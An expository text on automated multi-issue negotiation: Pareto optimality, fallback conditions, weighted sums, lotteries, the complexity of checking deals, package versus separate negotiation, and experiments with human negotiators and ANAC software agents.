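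Conversely, every Pareto optimal package $y$ solves the tradeoff problem for some fallback, namely $F_b = U_b(y)$, so the fallback only determines which point of the frontier the agents reach. In long negotiations, a may have to approximate the later rounds and so misjudge b's fallback. If a solves the first round exactly but sets the fallback too high, it concedes more than it had to, but the deal is still Pareto optimal. If it sets the fallback too low, b refuses, and what they have to divide shrinks before the next round. Approximating only the later rounds therefore wastes utility only when b refuses.

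The efficiency part of the 2006 claim is therefore true only of agents that stop short of the optimum. Agents can reach the optimum when returns diminish or when there are few issues, but they may have to stop short when there are many interdependent issues.

Even then, only part of the proposer's loss is inefficiency. When the workshops with square-root utilities used one straight line per issue, a got 2.50 instead of 2.72, but b got 1.73 instead of 1.50. a could have had 2.61 with b still getting 1.73, so about half of a's loss of 0.22 was a transfer to b and the rest was inefficiency.

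Conversely, a small loss for the proposer can accompany a larger one for the other agent. If a's offer is within η of its optimum, a package that dominates the offer can raise a's utility by at most η, but it might raise b's by much more. With concave utilities, b's gain is at most η/λ, where λ is the rate at which a loses utility as b gains it at the optimum. In the square-root example λ was 0.424, so if an offer is 0.01 below a's optimum, a dominating package could give b up to 0.024 more.

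### Exactly the fallback, or at least the fallback

Fatima and colleagues use two versions of the fallback condition. Agent b accepts any package worth at least its fallback, but a's tradeoff problem requires a package worth exactly b's fallback to b. The two versions give the same result when a always wants more of every issue and can take back any excess in small slices. In other cases, requiring exact equality can rule out deals that both agents prefer.

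Suppose the workshops have to set the temperature of a shared drying room on a scale from 0 to 1, and both like the middle best. A setting of $x$ is worth $4x(1-x)$ to each of them. With two rounds and δ = 0.5, b would choose the middle in round 2, so its fallback is 0.5 after discounting. In round 1, only the settings 0.146 and 0.854 give b exactly 0.5, and a also gets 0.5 from them. The middle setting would give each workshop 1, but the equation excludes it because b would get more than 0.5. Even an exact solver, which finds the best package the equation allows, would therefore give each workshop only half the utility it could have.

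The equation can lead to a wasteful deal even when utilities are linear. In Fatima and colleagues' form of interdependence, an agent's adjusted weight for an issue may be negative. Suppose a's weights are −0.5 for the machine and 2.5 for the timber, while b's weights remain 2 and 1 and its fallback remains 1.5. To give b exactly 1.5, a hands over three quarters of the machine week and keeps a quarter that it doesn't want. The utilities are then 2.375 for a and 1.5 for b. Handing over the whole week would raise them to 2.5 and 2. With negative weights, Fatima and colleagues' optimality result extends to interdependent issues only if the fallback is treated as a minimum, though they call the extension obvious.

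With indivisible issues, the equation may have no solution, for example when b's weights are 3, 5 and 6 and its fallback is 7.

### What a weighted sum can't find

A program can also look for efficient deals without a fallback constraint, by maximising a weighted sum of the two utilities,

$$w\,U_a(x) + (1-w)\,U_b(x), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

Any package that maximises this sum is Pareto optimal, for the same reason as one that maximises social welfare. Trying different values of $w$ therefore gives Pareto-optimal packages, but not necessarily all of them.

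If the frontier is concave, optimizing weighted sums of the objectives misses little of it. In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) study problems with several objectives, such as choosing which websites to query based on cost, delay and quality. They show that when the objectives are linear and the set of options is convex, solving the weighted problem for a limited list of weights can approximate the whole frontier.

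Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can miss Pareto-optimal deals when the frontier bends inward. Suppose a gets a share $x$ of one divisible issue, worth $x^2$ to a and $(1-x)^2$ to b. Every split is Pareto optimal, since one agent can gain only if the other loses. But $wx^2 + (1-w)(1-x)^2$ is a convex function of $x$, so its maximum is always at an end. Agent a gets everything if $w$ is above one half, b gets everything if it is below, and the two extremes tie at exactly one half. No weight returns a split that gives both agents a share. The tradeoff problem can return such splits, and with a fallback of 0.25 for b it returns the equal one.

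According to *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023), when two objectives are being minimized and the weighted problem can be solved exactly, weighted sums can produce a set of solutions with a useful guarantee. For every possible solution, the set contains one whose value on each objective is at most slightly more than twice as large. No such guarantee holds when utilities are being maximized, as the divided issue shows. An equal split gives both agents 0.25, while each extreme gives one of them 0, which is not within any factor of 0.25.

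With equal weights, the sum of the agents' utilities is social welfare. Robu and Klein describe a Pareto optimal outcome as one that maximises this sum. This is correct in their model because the deal includes a payment, so agents whose bundle doesn't maximise the sum can switch to one that does and share the gain. Without payments, the deal that maximises welfare is usually only one point on the Pareto frontier, and it may give b less than its fallback.

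### When a coin toss beats every split

If two agents equally split the issue in which a share $x$ is worth $x^2$, each gets a utility of 0.25. If they toss a coin for the whole issue, each has an expected utility of 0.5. The equal split is Pareto optimal among deterministic packages but not when lotteries are also allowed, so whether a package is Pareto optimal depends on which deals the agents are willing to consider.

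Lotteries make an even larger difference under a deadline. With two rounds and δ = 0.5, b's fallback utility is 0.5. Without a lottery, a has to give b about 71% of the issue to match it, which leaves a with a utility of 0.09. If a offers b a 50% chance of getting the whole issue, both agents have an expected utility of 0.5.

Lotteries over packages let the agents reach any point on the straight line between two pairs of expected utilities, so the frontier no longer bends inward. They can also remove the computational difficulty. In the example with weights 3, 5 and 6, where a has increasing returns, a's best certain package is worth 6.33. One coin toss for all three issues gives b an expected utility equal to its fallback of 7 and gives a an expected 7, which is the upper bound. Agent a doesn't have to search for a good division. Lotteries don't help with every hard problem. Workshop a would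 still have to search for the best schedule of conflicting jobs, because the difficulty there is finding any good package.

The comparison assumes that each agent values a gamble at its expected utility. Even if $x^2$ describes the profit from a share of the machine, an owner who would go bankrupt without the machine would not consider an even chance of getting it half as good as having it. The loser must also honour the result, even though it could have got more by refusing. Workshops that divide the same machine every week can avoid both problems by taking turns.

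### Searching for a package that dominates the deal

To check a deal $\hat{x}$ that the agents have reached by approximation, one can make the present deal the fallback for both of them and solve

$$\text{maximise } U_a(y) + U_b(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_a(y) \ge U_a(\hat{x}), \quad U_b(y) \ge U_b(\hat{x}).$$

If the maximum is higher than the present total, the solution dominates the deal. If the two are equal, the deal is Pareto optimal. Alternatively, an agent can hold b's utility at its present level and maximise a's, then do the reverse. Both steps are needed when ties are possible, as with the idle half of the machine week.

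The check has to use the true utilities. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report*, warn that replacing curved utilities with linear ones can make it impossible to tell efficient offers from inefficient ones. In the example with weights 3, 5 and 6, both agents have the same weights after linearisation, so every package looks Pareto optimal, including the one that halves everything and gives agent a only 3.5.

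Comparing slopes is quicker than searching, but it is reliable only for concave utilities. Kersten and Noronha state the test of opposed gradients for "convex/concave utility functions", but an inefficient package can pass it when utilities are convex. For example, suppose two agents each value a share $x$ of either of two issues at $x^2$. Splitting both issues evenly passes the test and gives each agent 1/2, but each would get 1 by taking one whole issue.

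A negotiator can also use slopes to detect an inefficient offer when the other side's utility is private. In an invented case by Kersten and Noronha, a trade union and a company negotiate over the salary and the number of widgets the workers must make before they earn a bonus. The union considers offering a salary of $5,200 and 1,800 widgets. Its analyst estimates that, near this offer, the union would accept a higher widget requirement at a rate of about $270 in salary per thousand widgets. The analyst doesn't know the company's utility but is almost certain that a thousand widgets are worth between $300 and $3,000 to it. Anywhere in that range, both sides would gain from more widgets and a higher salary, so the offer is inefficient.

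Failing to find an improvement proves that a deal is Pareto optimal only if the search was exhaustive, and proving optimality can be as hard as finding the best deal. Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) give a short proof of this in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, for two agents with linear utilities and indivisible issues. Suppose agent b holds three items worth 3, 5 and 8 to either agent, and agent a holds a saw worth 8 to a and 8.5 to b. Agent a can give up the saw without losing only if it gets items worth at least 8 in return, and b gains only if those items are worth less than 8.5. An improvement therefore exists exactly when some of b's items add up to 8, half of their total. Here the last item alone is worth 8, and swapping it for the saw raises b's utility from 16 to 16.5 while a's stays at 8. If the items were instead worth 3, 5 and 6, and the saw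 were worth 7 to a and 7.5 to b, no subset would add up to 7, so the deal would be Pareto optimal.

Testing a deal of this kind thus means deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard. Aziz and colleagues classify the test as coNP-complete. A single better package quickly proves that a deal is not optimal, but nobody knows how to give a short, quickly checked proof for every optimal deal, and most researchers doubt that this is possible. As with the tradeoff itself, the test is hard for two agents only when the numbers are large, and Aziz and colleagues give a fast algorithm for small numbers. *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems* (2008) proved coNP-completeness for additive utilities, after it was already known for interdependent issues.

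### Bounds and the frontier

If an exhaustive search would take too long, the agent can compute an upper bound on a's utility with b's held at its present level. The gap between this bound and a's present utility limits how much a could still gain. A gap of zero proves that a can't gain anything, but a positive gap doesn't prove that it can, because the bound may be too high. In the example with weights 3, 5 and 6, the simplest bound is 7, which leaves a gap of 0.67 even for the best package. The gap doesn't directly measure what b could gain, so the agent should compute a second gap with the roles reversed.

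Unlike solving for a single fallback, tracing the frontier shows how much utility a loses as b's fallback rises. The agent solves the tradeoff problem for a series of fallbacks, from the least b could get to the most, and plots the results. When b's utility is linear with small whole-number weights, a single dynamic programming table is enough, because its last row contains a's best utility for every whole-number fallback. For the weights 3, 5 and 6, a can get 8 when b's fallback is 6, 6.33 when it is 7 and 6 when it is 8. Raising b's fallback from 6 to 7 therefore lowers a's utility by 1.67, while raising it from 7 to 8 lowers it by only 0.33.

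The complete frontier is usually too large to compute. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008) notes that it typically has exponentially many points in discrete problems and infinitely many in continuous ones. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis therefore use an ε-approximate frontier, a set of packages such that, for any package $y$, some package in the set gives each agent at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ times its utility from $y$. They prove that such a set of manageable size always exists.

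For two agents, a and b, we can divide the range of a's utility into bands whose upper end is 5% above the lower end, and keep the package b likes best in each band. Compared with any other package in its band, the one we keep gives b at least as much utility and a at most about 5% less. If a's utility ranges from 0.1 to 10, there are 95 bands, so 95 packages are enough even if billions are possible.

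Finding those packages can still be hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that a program can build an ε-approximate frontier in polynomial time if and only if it can solve a "gap problem" (unrelated to the gap above) in polynomial time. Given a target utility for each agent, the program must either find a package that meets both targets or show that no package exceeds both by a factor of 1 + δ, where δ is a small tolerance. If some package meets both targets but none exceeds them by that factor, either answer is acceptable, which makes the problem easier than an exact search.

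A negotiator can't always accept this leniency, because b will refuse an offer 1% below its fallback. The 95 packages avoid this problem because they are exact in b's utility and approximate only in a's. *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) studies such sets. But *Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that being able to solve the gap problem is not enough, in general, to compute sets that are exact in some of the objectives.

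### Measuring the waste

Researchers who compare negotiation methods usually want a single number for how inefficient a deal is, such as its distance to the frontier or its share of the maximum social welfare. A third measure, based on an idea of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, is the smallest ε for which no package raises both utilities by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The table gives all three measures for the workshops with linear utilities, whose frontier has its corner at (2, 2).

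| What workshop a gives up | Utilities (a, b) | Pareto optimal | Distance to the frontier | Share of maximum welfare | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0) | yes | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Half of each issue | (1.5, 1.5) | no | 0.67 | 75% | 33% |
| 90% of the machine, 5% of the timber | (2, 1.85) | no | 0.07 | 96% | 2.6% |
| 5% of the timber | (2.9, 0.05) | no | 0.07 | 74% | 2.6% |

High welfare does not imply Pareto optimality. The deal with 96% of the maximum welfare is not Pareto optimal, but the deal in which agent a keeps everything is, even though it reaches only 75%. *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions* (2026) makes the same point about approximation algorithms, whose guarantees "should not be conflated with Pareto optimality".

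Welfare and distance also depend on the units. Doubling all of b's utilities lowers the deal in which a keeps everything from 75% to 50% of the maximum welfare, although neither agent's preferences have changed. The smallest ε doesn't depend on the units, but it can be small even when one agent's loss is large. In each of the last two rows, b could gain 0.15 without lowering a's utility. This would raise b's utility by 8% in one case and quadruple it in the other, yet ε is 2.6% in both. Reporting how much each agent could gain with the other's utility held fixed would show these losses.

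### Improving the deal after the agreement

If a check finds a better package, the agents can still adopt it. In *Post-settlement settlements*, Raiffa proposed that negotiators who have reached an agreement look for another that both prefer. Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that the parties pause before carrying out the agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it for both. Since the first agreement stands unless both accept the new one, neither can end up worse off by its own estimate.

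Suppose the agents with weights 3, 5 and 6 have agreed that a keeps issue 2 and a third of issue 3, which is worth 5.67 to a and 7 to b. The best package for a would raise a's utility to 6.33 but leave b at 7, so b would have no reason to reopen the deal. If a instead keeps only issue 3, a gets 6 and b gets 8. The agents won't find this package by small adjustments, because the first agreement is a local optimum, so one of them or a mediator has to propose the whole exchange at once.

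An existing agreement makes it harder to find an efficient deal. Aziz and colleagues point out that with linear utilities and indivisible issues, a Pareto optimal package is easy to find by giving each item to the agent who values it most. Finding one that leaves neither agent worse off than the present deal is NP-hard, because it would also settle whether the present deal is optimal. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) considers two agents whose deal is envy-free, meaning that neither prefers the other's share. They can always reach a Pareto optimal deal without creating envy, but deciding whether their present deal can be improved is NP-complete. Any package that both agents prefer to the present deal is still worth adopting, even if it isn't Pareto optimal.

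Negotiators may refuse an improvement even when somebody finds one. In Kersten and Noronha's invented case, the union and the company agree on a salary of $4,700 and 3,300 widgets. The analyst, who knows both utilities, suggests two better packages, one of which would raise the company's utility from 25.1 to 26.8. The company's negotiators reply that the tradeoffs behind these figures are only averages of their members' views. They recognise one of the packages as clearly better than the agreement but can't choose between the two. The discussion with the union goes much the same way, and the original agreement stands. Kersten and Noronha also cite an experiment in which students declined to move from an inefficient agreement to an efficient one. An improvement is easier to accept when each side's gain is clearly larger than the error in its estimated utilities, so a mediator should look for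 a package that gives both sides a noticeable gain, even if another one is closer to the frontier.

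## Package deal or separate negotiations when the tradeoff is only approximate

An agent can avoid the hard tradeoff problem by settling each issue separately, but it gives up the gains from trading one issue against another. If agents can only approximate the best package, a package deal is worthwhile only when those gains exceed the loss from approximation.

### One equation per issue

In a separate negotiation over one divisible issue, the proposer offers the smallest share that matches the other agent's fallback on that issue. If utility always rises with the share, the proposer can find this share by solving one equation in one unknown, whatever the shape of the curve. For example, if b values a share at its square, then with two rounds and δ = 0.5, a offers b about 71%. Because a has no other issues to combine with this one, it can't get stuck at a local optimum.

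With $m$ issues and $n$ rounds, the agents solve on the order of $mn$ such equations. A package deal that approximates each utility curve with one straight line also takes O($mn$) time, so separate negotiations are no faster than this crudest approximation, but they can use the true curves.

### The simulations of 2009

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2009), who prove the ε bound for linearised package deals, also compare the two procedures by simulation. The simulated agents negotiated over 50 to 100 issues, with weights drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 and discount factors (δ) from 0.1 to 0.9. Each setting had ten random draws. When the same agent made the first offer on every issue, the package deal raised social welfare by about 8% at δ = 0.1 and about 25% at δ = 0.9.

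A calculation for two rounds and a very large number of issues explains why the gain depends on δ. Let the weights be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and let a move first. In separate negotiations, a keeps 1 − δ of every issue and b gets δ. The average weight is 50 for both agents, so welfare is 50 per issue at any δ. In the package deal, a gives up the issues whose ratio of a's weight to b's is below some λ. For λ up to 1, this gives b an average of $100\lambda/3$ per issue and costs a only $100\lambda^2/6$. Agent b's fallback is $50\delta$ per issue, so λ = 1.5δ, and for δ up to two thirds the utilities per issue are

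$$U_a = 50 - 37.5\,\delta^2, \qquad U_b = 50\,\delta.$$

At δ = 0.1, the package deal raises welfare by only 9%, because b's fallback is so small that there is little to trade. At δ = 0.9, a has to give b much more utility, and choosing the right issues raises welfare by 27%. Both figures are close to the simulated values.

### Letting a different agent open on each issue

In a second comparison, the first mover in the separate negotiations was chosen issue by issue to give the higher welfare. At δ = 0.1, separate negotiations then gave about 14–16% higher welfare than the package deal, and b got roughly six times as much utility. From δ = 0.3 upwards, the package deal gave higher welfare.

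The two workshops with linear utilities illustrate the rule. With two rounds and δ = 0.1, the agent that opens on an issue keeps 90% of it. Workshop b values the machine more and workshop a values the timber more, so under the rule, b opens on the machine and a opens on the timber.

| Procedure at δ = 0.1 | a's utility | b's utility | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package deal, a opens | 2.85 | 0.3 | 3.15 |
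| Separate negotiations, a opens on both issues | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Separate negotiations, first mover by the rule | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The rule acts as a crude tradeoff because each agent gets most of the issue it values more, even though the agents never exchange one issue for another. The tradeoff is crude because δ fixes the size of the shares. At δ = 0.5, each agent gets half of each issue regardless of who makes the first offer, so the rule has no effect.

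In the calculation with many issues, the highest possible welfare per issue is 66.7, reached only when every issue goes to the agent that values it more.

| δ | Package deal, a opens | Separate, a opens on all | Separate, first mover by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 50 | 63.3 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 | 50 | 60.0 |
| 0.3 | 61.6 | 50 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 65.6 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 63.3 | 50 | 63.3 |

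The package deal overtakes the rule at δ = 2/9 (about 0.22), which fits the simulations. The tie at δ = 0.9 occurs only because there are two rounds. With two rounds, the responder gets 90% of an issue, so the rule has the agent that values the issue less make the first offer. With a distant deadline, the first mover gets about 53% at δ = 0.9, so it hardly matters who makes the first offer, and the package deal leads 66.6 to 50.9.

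### Why the theorem of 2006 still holds

These results don't contradict the theorem that the package deal is best for both agents, because the theorem assumes that the same agent moves first on every issue in every procedure. In their proof, Fatima and colleagues compare the procedures "given the agent that will be the first mover", whereas the rule gives b the first move on about half of the issues.

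One agent can be worse off even when welfare rises. In the calculation for δ = 0.1, b's utility per issue rises from 5 to 31.7, but a's falls from 49.6 to 31.7, so an agent that already has the right to open on every issue would refuse the rule. If a coin toss decided who opens the package deal, each agent would expect 27.3 on average, and both would prefer the rule. At δ = 0.3, both would prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected 30.8, compared with 28.3 under the rule. The rule also needs someone who knows both agents' weights, and an agent could overstate its weights to get more first moves.

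Models with different bargaining rules give the package deal more qualified support. Inderst's *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* lets the agents choose what to bargain over and sets no deadline. In this model, packages should prevail when the issues are unrelated, but there can be several equilibria, some with considerable delay. Lang and Rosenthal (2001), in *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, conclude that offers on only some of the issues can be sensible in realistic settings, and that requiring every offer to cover all of them may harm one or both parties. Agents can avoid this harm if bundling is optional.

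### What the linear approximations leave out

The main limitation of the 2009 comparison is that it uses the linear approximations for both procedures. The paper gives error bands in units of ε, so readers can't tell how wide they are without knowing the true utility curves. If agent a values each of 100 issues at its weight times $x^2$, the largest error on one issue is 25 and the bound $2m\eta$ is 5,000. At δ = 0.1, the two procedures differ by only about 460 in total welfare when agent a makes the first offer on every issue.

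The approximation errors also don't cancel when the two procedures are compared. The lines are exact for issues that aren't split. The greedy rule splits at most one issue, so the linear values are almost exact for the linearised package deal, but they can be badly wrong for separate negotiations, which split every issue.

The next table repeats the calculation with many issues, two rounds and δ = 0.5, but uses the true utility curves. Both agents' curves have the same shape, agent a makes the first offer on every issue, and agent b gets 25 per issue in every case. The entries are a's utility per issue.

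| Utility per issue, times its weight | Separate negotiations | Package deal, one line per issue | Exact package deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| x | 25 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| x² | 4.3 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

Comparing the two procedures using linear approximations would give the middle row's result in all three cases. With increasing returns, that result greatly understates the advantage of bundling, because separate negotiations leave each agent with part of every issue, and parts are worth little. With diminishing returns, splitting every issue is nearly optimal, and separate negotiations beat the linearised package deal. But agents don't need the linear approximation in this case, because the search for equal ratios finds the exact package quickly.

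The same thing happens with few issues. In the example with weights 3, 5 and 6, where a has increasing returns, the agents' linearised weights are identical, so a linear comparison shows no gain from bundling. But a actually gets 3.5 from separate negotiations and at least 5.67 from any package that the greedy rule selects.

If instead b has the increasing returns and a's utility is linear, b may refuse the uncorrected greedy package and leave a with nothing. Separate negotiations based on b's true curve would be worth 4.10 to a, and the corrected package would be worth 6.55.

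With two rounds and separable utilities, a proposer can ensure that bundling never leaves it worse off than separate negotiations. It computes its separate offer on each issue, combines these offers into one package, and proposes either that package or its approximate optimum, whichever gives it more true utility. Agent b will accept the combined package because its fallback for the whole is the sum of its fallbacks for the parts. With more rounds this guarantee can fail, since b may have a profitable tradeoff of its own in the next round and hold out for more.

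A direct test of the two procedures would start with the true nonlinear utilities, and agents would compute package offers with an approximation method and separate offers with the exact curves. Researchers would then check whether the other agent accepts each offer, include the utility lost when an offer is refused, and measure both agents' true utilities from the final deal. For small problems, a global solver could compute the exact package deal as a benchmark. Researchers should also vary the curvature separately from δ and report each agent's utility as well as welfare, since the first-mover rule mainly redistributes utility when δ is low.

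### Bundling some of the issues

Agents can also bundle the issues in groups. Fatima and colleagues note that with nonlinear utilities, the computing time then depends on the group with the hardest tradeoff problem. Grouping can greatly reduce the computation. If agent a has increasing returns on 40 issues and agent b's utility is linear, there are about 22 trillion ways to choose one issue to split and assign the others. Dividing the issues into four groups of ten reduces the total to 20,480.

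The choice of groups determines how much of the gain survives. In the 2006 example with three issues, a's weights are 1, 2 and 3 and b's are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Agent b gets 0.875 under every grouping, while a gets the following:

| Issues bundled | a's utility |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.375 |
| All three | 5.125 |

Bundling issues 1 and 3 is the best partial option because their ratios, 1 and 12, are furthest apart. Agents that can't handle the full package should therefore group issues that they rank very differently rather than issues that seem similar.

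Interdependence is a reason to keep issues in the same group. If a workshop can use the machine only when it has timber, it can't value a share of the machine until it knows how the timber negotiation will end. Negotiating the issues separately then no longer reduces them to one-variable problems. In *Multi-deal Negotiation*, Baarslag (2024) describes a magazine publisher that buys ink from several suppliers and has to obtain from one what it fails to get from another. He calls coordinating such negotiations an open challenge. When only price and quantity matter, the buyer can fill its order from the cheapest seller first. With three sellers of up to ten litres each, it then has to consider 33 cases instead of 1,331. Baarslag says this approach still needs work for general utilities with several issues, and even more for nonlinear ones with complex interdependencies.

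### Bundling when costs are private

Bundling can also help an agent that lacks the information to compute a tradeoff. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021) gives an example in which a buyer values each of three items at 0.5. The seller's costs are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, so they should trade the first and third items, for a total gain of 0.2. The buyer knows this total but not the individual costs. In a single round, the buyer makes a set of take-it-or-leave-it offers and the seller chooses which to accept.

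The buyer can offer to buy any bundle for 0.2 less than its own value for it, which is 0.3 for one item, 0.8 for two and 1.3 for all three. The efficient bundle, at 0.8, is the only one the seller can sell without a loss. The seller would just break even, so in practice the buyer would add a small amount. The seller identifies the efficient bundle, so the buyer doesn't need to know the seller's costs. If the buyer could only name a price for each item, it would have to offer its full value of 0.5 for each to be certain of an efficient trade, and would gain nothing. Bochet and colleagues cite a more general theorem that when both sides know the total gain, every equilibrium is efficient if bundling is allowed, and no equilibrium is efficient otherwise. The values in this model are additive, so it doesn't show what happens with curved utilities.

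### Choosing a procedure

The evidence supports the following choices, though several of them are inferences that nobody has tested in simulations with true nonlinear utilities.

| Situation | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear utilities, same agent opens on everything | Package deal | 2006 theorem and 2009 simulations |
| δ around 0.1, aim is high welfare, first mover can vary by issue | Separate negotiations with the first-mover rule | 2009 simulations, on linear approximations |
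| δ of 0.3 or more, same aim | Package deal | 2009 simulations, on linear approximations |
| Diminishing returns for both agents | Package deal with equal ratios; separate negotiations if the only alternative is one line per issue | Inference from the calculations above |
| Increasing returns | Package deal, even a roughly computed one, after checking b's true utility | Inference from the calculations above |
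| Interdependent issues | Linked issues in one package or group | Theorem for the linear form of 2006; otherwise inference |
| Unknown approximation error | The better of the approximate package and the combined separate offers | Proof for two rounds and separable utilities; otherwise inference |

If the links between interdependent issues are too dense for Robu and Klein's graph-cutting search, any way of grouping the issues cuts some links. The agents then have to weigh the utility they lose by cutting those links against the error of a heuristic search over the whole package.

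## Tests with people and with software negotiators

Proofs and worked examples show how much utility a poorly computed package can lose, but not how often negotiators lose it in practice. A negotiator may also get a poor deal because it doesn't know what the other side wants or because it bargains badly. The size of the problem helps to separate these causes, because the difficulty of computing can't explain much of the loss if a computer could check every possible package in an instant.

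### People with curved preferences

Northcraft, Brodt and Neale set out a theory of nonlinear preferences in a 1995 paper subtitled "Why Some Concessions Are More Equal Than Others". A negotiator with increasing returns on an issue loses the most utility from the first concession, and one with diminishing returns loses the most from the last. The other side sees only the size of each concession and can easily misjudge its generosity.

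Northcraft, Preston and colleagues (1998), in *Non-linear Preference Functions and Negotiated Outcomes*, tested the effect of nonlinear preferences in a role play between buyers and sellers. The negotiators had linear preferences, increasing marginal utility or decreasing marginal utility, and the pairs were either friends or strangers. The researchers expected friends to communicate better, so they predicted that friendship would change how preferences affect the settlement.

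The shape of the preferences strongly affected what the pairs agreed to. Friendship changed this effect, but differences in communication did not explain the change. The experiment is good evidence that curvature influences real settlements. It is less informative about computation, because the best package for a given pair of utilities is the same whether the negotiators are friends or strangers.

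Vetschera studied preferences that people had stated for themselves. The data come from 2,250 negotiations on Inspire, an online negotiation system, between 1996 and 2004. In each one, a buyer and a supplier of bicycle parts negotiated over price, delivery time, payment terms and returns. With three to five options per issue, there were 180 possible contracts. Each user rated the options and then some complete packages, and Inspire turned the ratings into an additive utility with a separate curve for each issue. Many of these curves were convex:

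| Issue | Buyers with a convex curve | Sellers with a convex curve |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 36% | 32% |
| Delivery time | 55% | 17% |
| Payment terms | 21% | 22% |
| Returns | 41% | 19% |

The large difference on delivery may be partly an artefact of the unevenly spaced options, which were 20, 30, 45 and 60 days. A user who treats them as evenly spaced gives each step a third of the total utility. For a buyer, the last improvement (from 30 to 20 days) adds a third for only ten days, which makes the curve convex. For a seller, the same ten days are the first improvement, so the curve is concave.

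Even excluding delivery, only about one pair in eight would have no convex curve on either side if the shapes on the other three issues were independent of one another. Tradeoffs are easy to compute when both agents have diminishing returns, but this may therefore be uncommon in practice. However, the classification counts even slight curvature, and a nearly linear curve causes little trouble.

Vetschera expected negotiators with convex curves to bargain harder and get better terms, and they usually did. Convex curves improved the price by about 5 cents for buyers and 3 cents for sellers, within a range of 90 cents. Giving price another tenth of the total weight had about the same effect for buyers. However, buyers with convex curves got worse payment terms.

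Convexity also made failure more likely. About 28% of the negotiations ended without an agreement, and each additional issue on which the buyer had a convex curve multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.19, enough to raise a 28% risk to 31%. But curvature was at most a minor reason for failure, because the statistical model, which also included how far the two sides' priorities clashed, explained only about 3% of the variation in whether the parties agreed.

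Among the people who used Inspire up to March 1998 and reached an agreement, only 46% had a Pareto optimal one. Inspire had both parties' utilities and could check all 180 contracts, so computation wasn't the obstacle. After an inefficient agreement, it showed the parties better contracts. The negotiators had missed these contracts because each knew only their own preferences, or because of how they bargained.

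According to *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, only 20.8% of negotiators were willing to accept the improvements that Inspire proposed. The paper suggests that preferences may change during a negotiation, so a contract that looks better under the original utilities may no longer appeal. Vetschera's data are consistent with this. About 23% of users stated their utilities more than once, and 42% of the revisions came at least a week after the previous version.

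Some users had also misunderstood their role. Depending on the role and the issue, 8% to 34% entered preferences that didn't consistently match the direction in their instructions, and Vetschera found that their agreements shifted toward the preferences they entered. Anyone who judged efficiency by the instructions would misclassify some of these deals.

### A competition with 10⁵⁰ packages

Software negotiators can take on problems that are much too large to enumerate. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. It used additive utilities and fairly small domains until 2013, but in 2014 the organisers made search the main challenge. Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues describe the rules and results in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*.

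Two agents had three minutes to agree, by alternating offers, on 10, 30 or 50 issues with ten options each, which gives 10¹⁰, 10³⁰ or 10⁵⁰ possible packages. Each agent's utility was a sum of weighted constraints, the form that Ito, Hattori and Klein had used for mediated bidding. The agents didn't know each other's utilities or strategies. They couldn't read their own constraints either, and could only use the program to find the utility of a particular package.

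This last rule makes the problem harder than it is for a negotiator that can write down its own preferences. Suppose a utility consists of ten constraints with positive weights. An agent that can read them can check all 1,024 combinations for overlap and find its best package exactly, whether there are ten issues or fifty. An agent that can only ask for values can't do this, cut a utility graph, or calculate the bounds that branch and bound requires, so it has to search by trial and error.

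Teams submitted 21 agents, of which 19 ran correctly and ten reached the final. The table shows the search methods and average scores of seven of the finalists.

| Agent | Search method | Own utility (rank) | Social welfare (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentM | Simulated annealing, guided by the values the opponent offers most often | 0.755 (1) | 1.645 (1) |
| DoNA | Random sampling, with a bargaining strategy chosen from the scenario's basic settings | 0.742 (2) | 1.474 (8) |
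| Gangster | Two genetic algorithms, one global and one local | 0.741 (3) | 1.627 (2) |
| WhaleAgent | Hill climbing, then annealing from a random start if that fails | 0.711 (4) | 1.603 (4) |
| Group2Agent | Greedy search along one issue at a time | 0.708 (5) | 1.562 (6) |
| E2Agent | Simulated annealing | 0.704 (6) | 1.609 (3) |
| kGAgent | Genetic algorithm that looks for the whole frontier | 0.677 (7) | 1.463 (10) |

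A genetic algorithm keeps a collection of packages, combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes to the results. Gangster used this method to find packages that met a target for its own utility. kGAgent used a version designed for several objectives, and estimated the opponent's utility from combinations of values in the opponent's past offers. In theory, kGAgent's method comes closest to solving the tradeoff problem, but kGAgent finished last on social welfare. DoNA hardly searched. It chose its bargaining strategy based on the discount factor and the value of ending without a deal, and ranked second on individual utility.

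The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the agents searched. Group2Agent's developers reported that their search method averaged a welfare of 1.79, only 0.03 below the optimum, and found the optimum in 3 of 25 attempts. In the final, the agent averaged 1.56. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios, but an agent in a real negotiation also has to guess what the opponent wants and get it to agree in time.

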